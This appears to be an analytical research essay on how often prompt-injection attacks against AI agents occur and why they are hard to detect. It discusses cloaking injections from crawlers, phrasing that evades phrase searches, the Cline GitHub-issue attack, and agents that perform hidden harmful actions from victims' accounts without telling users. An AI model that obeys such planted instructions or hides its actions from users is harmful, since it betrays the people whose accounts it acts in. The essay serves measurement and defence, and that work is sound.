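Injections are hard to search for because they are ordinary text. A virus scanner can look for program code that doesn't belong in a letter, but a legitimate email may contain an instruction to forward a document. Google found that most of its initial matches were harmless, largely because people who write about prompt injection quote examples. Unit 42's report opens with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the commands in it, and a scanner would have to distinguish that instruction from a malicious one.

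Searching for known phrases is also more likely to find the crudest attacks. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections they collected contained an open instruction to drop the current task, but most of their search phrases were orders of this kind. The attacks that work best on recent models don't need such phrases. Wu and colleagues' emails, for example, only described a fault in the mailbox and a way to fix it. Google's and Forcepoint's methods would probably miss a web page written in that style, so the two companies' finding that attacks are unsophisticated is partly a result of how they searched.

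Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that a careful attacker can hide an injection from searchers by showing it only to certain agents. Common Crawl would then store a harmless version of the page. It also leaves out most social media and anything that requires a login, including private email, shared documents and company chat, where an agent is more likely to have access to something valuable.

Someone with access to a product's logs could see more, but the logs belong to the vendor or its customers and contain private conversations. A successful attack may also look normal in the logs, because the agent uses the victim's account to send an email or open a link, as it does many times a day, and its reply doesn't have to mention the extra step. In the Arena, attackers usually had to hide the harmful action from the user to succeed, and they did so thousands of times.

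Investigators could reconstruct the Cline attack because it took place on a public project. The attacker's issue no longer exists on GitHub, but Bargury recovered it from an independent archive of GitHub activity. The attacker had also deleted files containing the program the agent was meant to run, and Bargury could not recover those. If the same agent had been sorting customer complaints inside a company, outsiders would have had no archive to search, and the company might have noticed only a few failed jobs.

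### Rare or seldom seen

The number of recorded attacks, $R$, depends on how many take place, $A$, and on the share that someone notices and reports, $d$:

$$R = A \times d$$

Ten records could mean ten attacks that all came to light, or 10,000 attacks of which one in a thousand did. The records alone don't show which, so it helps to consider places where $d$ should be fairly high.

On public web pages, attempts at theft through prompt injection seem to have been rare up to early 2026, at least those with familiar wording. Two separate searches of Common Crawl found very few, and Google would probably have recognised many of the published prompts if criminals had been copying them unchanged. A plausible reason is that, as Google points out, attackers weigh costs against benefits. Until recently, a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably, so ordinary phishing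 was a more dependable way to steal.

This is weak evidence about attacks on private accounts, where $d$ may be close to zero. A criminal who wants someone's email can send that person a message, which is easier and more precise than putting instructions on a public page and waiting for the right agent to visit. Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited EchoLeak is somewhat credible, because a vendor can check its own logs. But it covers only one flaw in one product, and Microsoft had an interest in reassuring its customers.

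Outsiders can also see much of what happens in open-source projects, and the Cline attack provides contrary evidence. An attacker found a usable injection and tried it on the real target within four weeks. The reward may explain the difference. Cline's agent offered a route to many developers' computers, whereas most agents that visited a random web page in 2025 offered little of value to an attacker.

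I think few attacks have been recorded on the public web mainly because they are rare there, while those elsewhere are mainly hard to observe. The web searches are also going out of date, since their newest data are from early 2026 and agents have since become more capable and criminals more interested. Repeating the searches every few months and publishing the totals would show whether the 32% rise continued. For private accounts, only vendors could supply the most useful figures, which are how many injections they find in their customers' email and how many of those led an agent to act.
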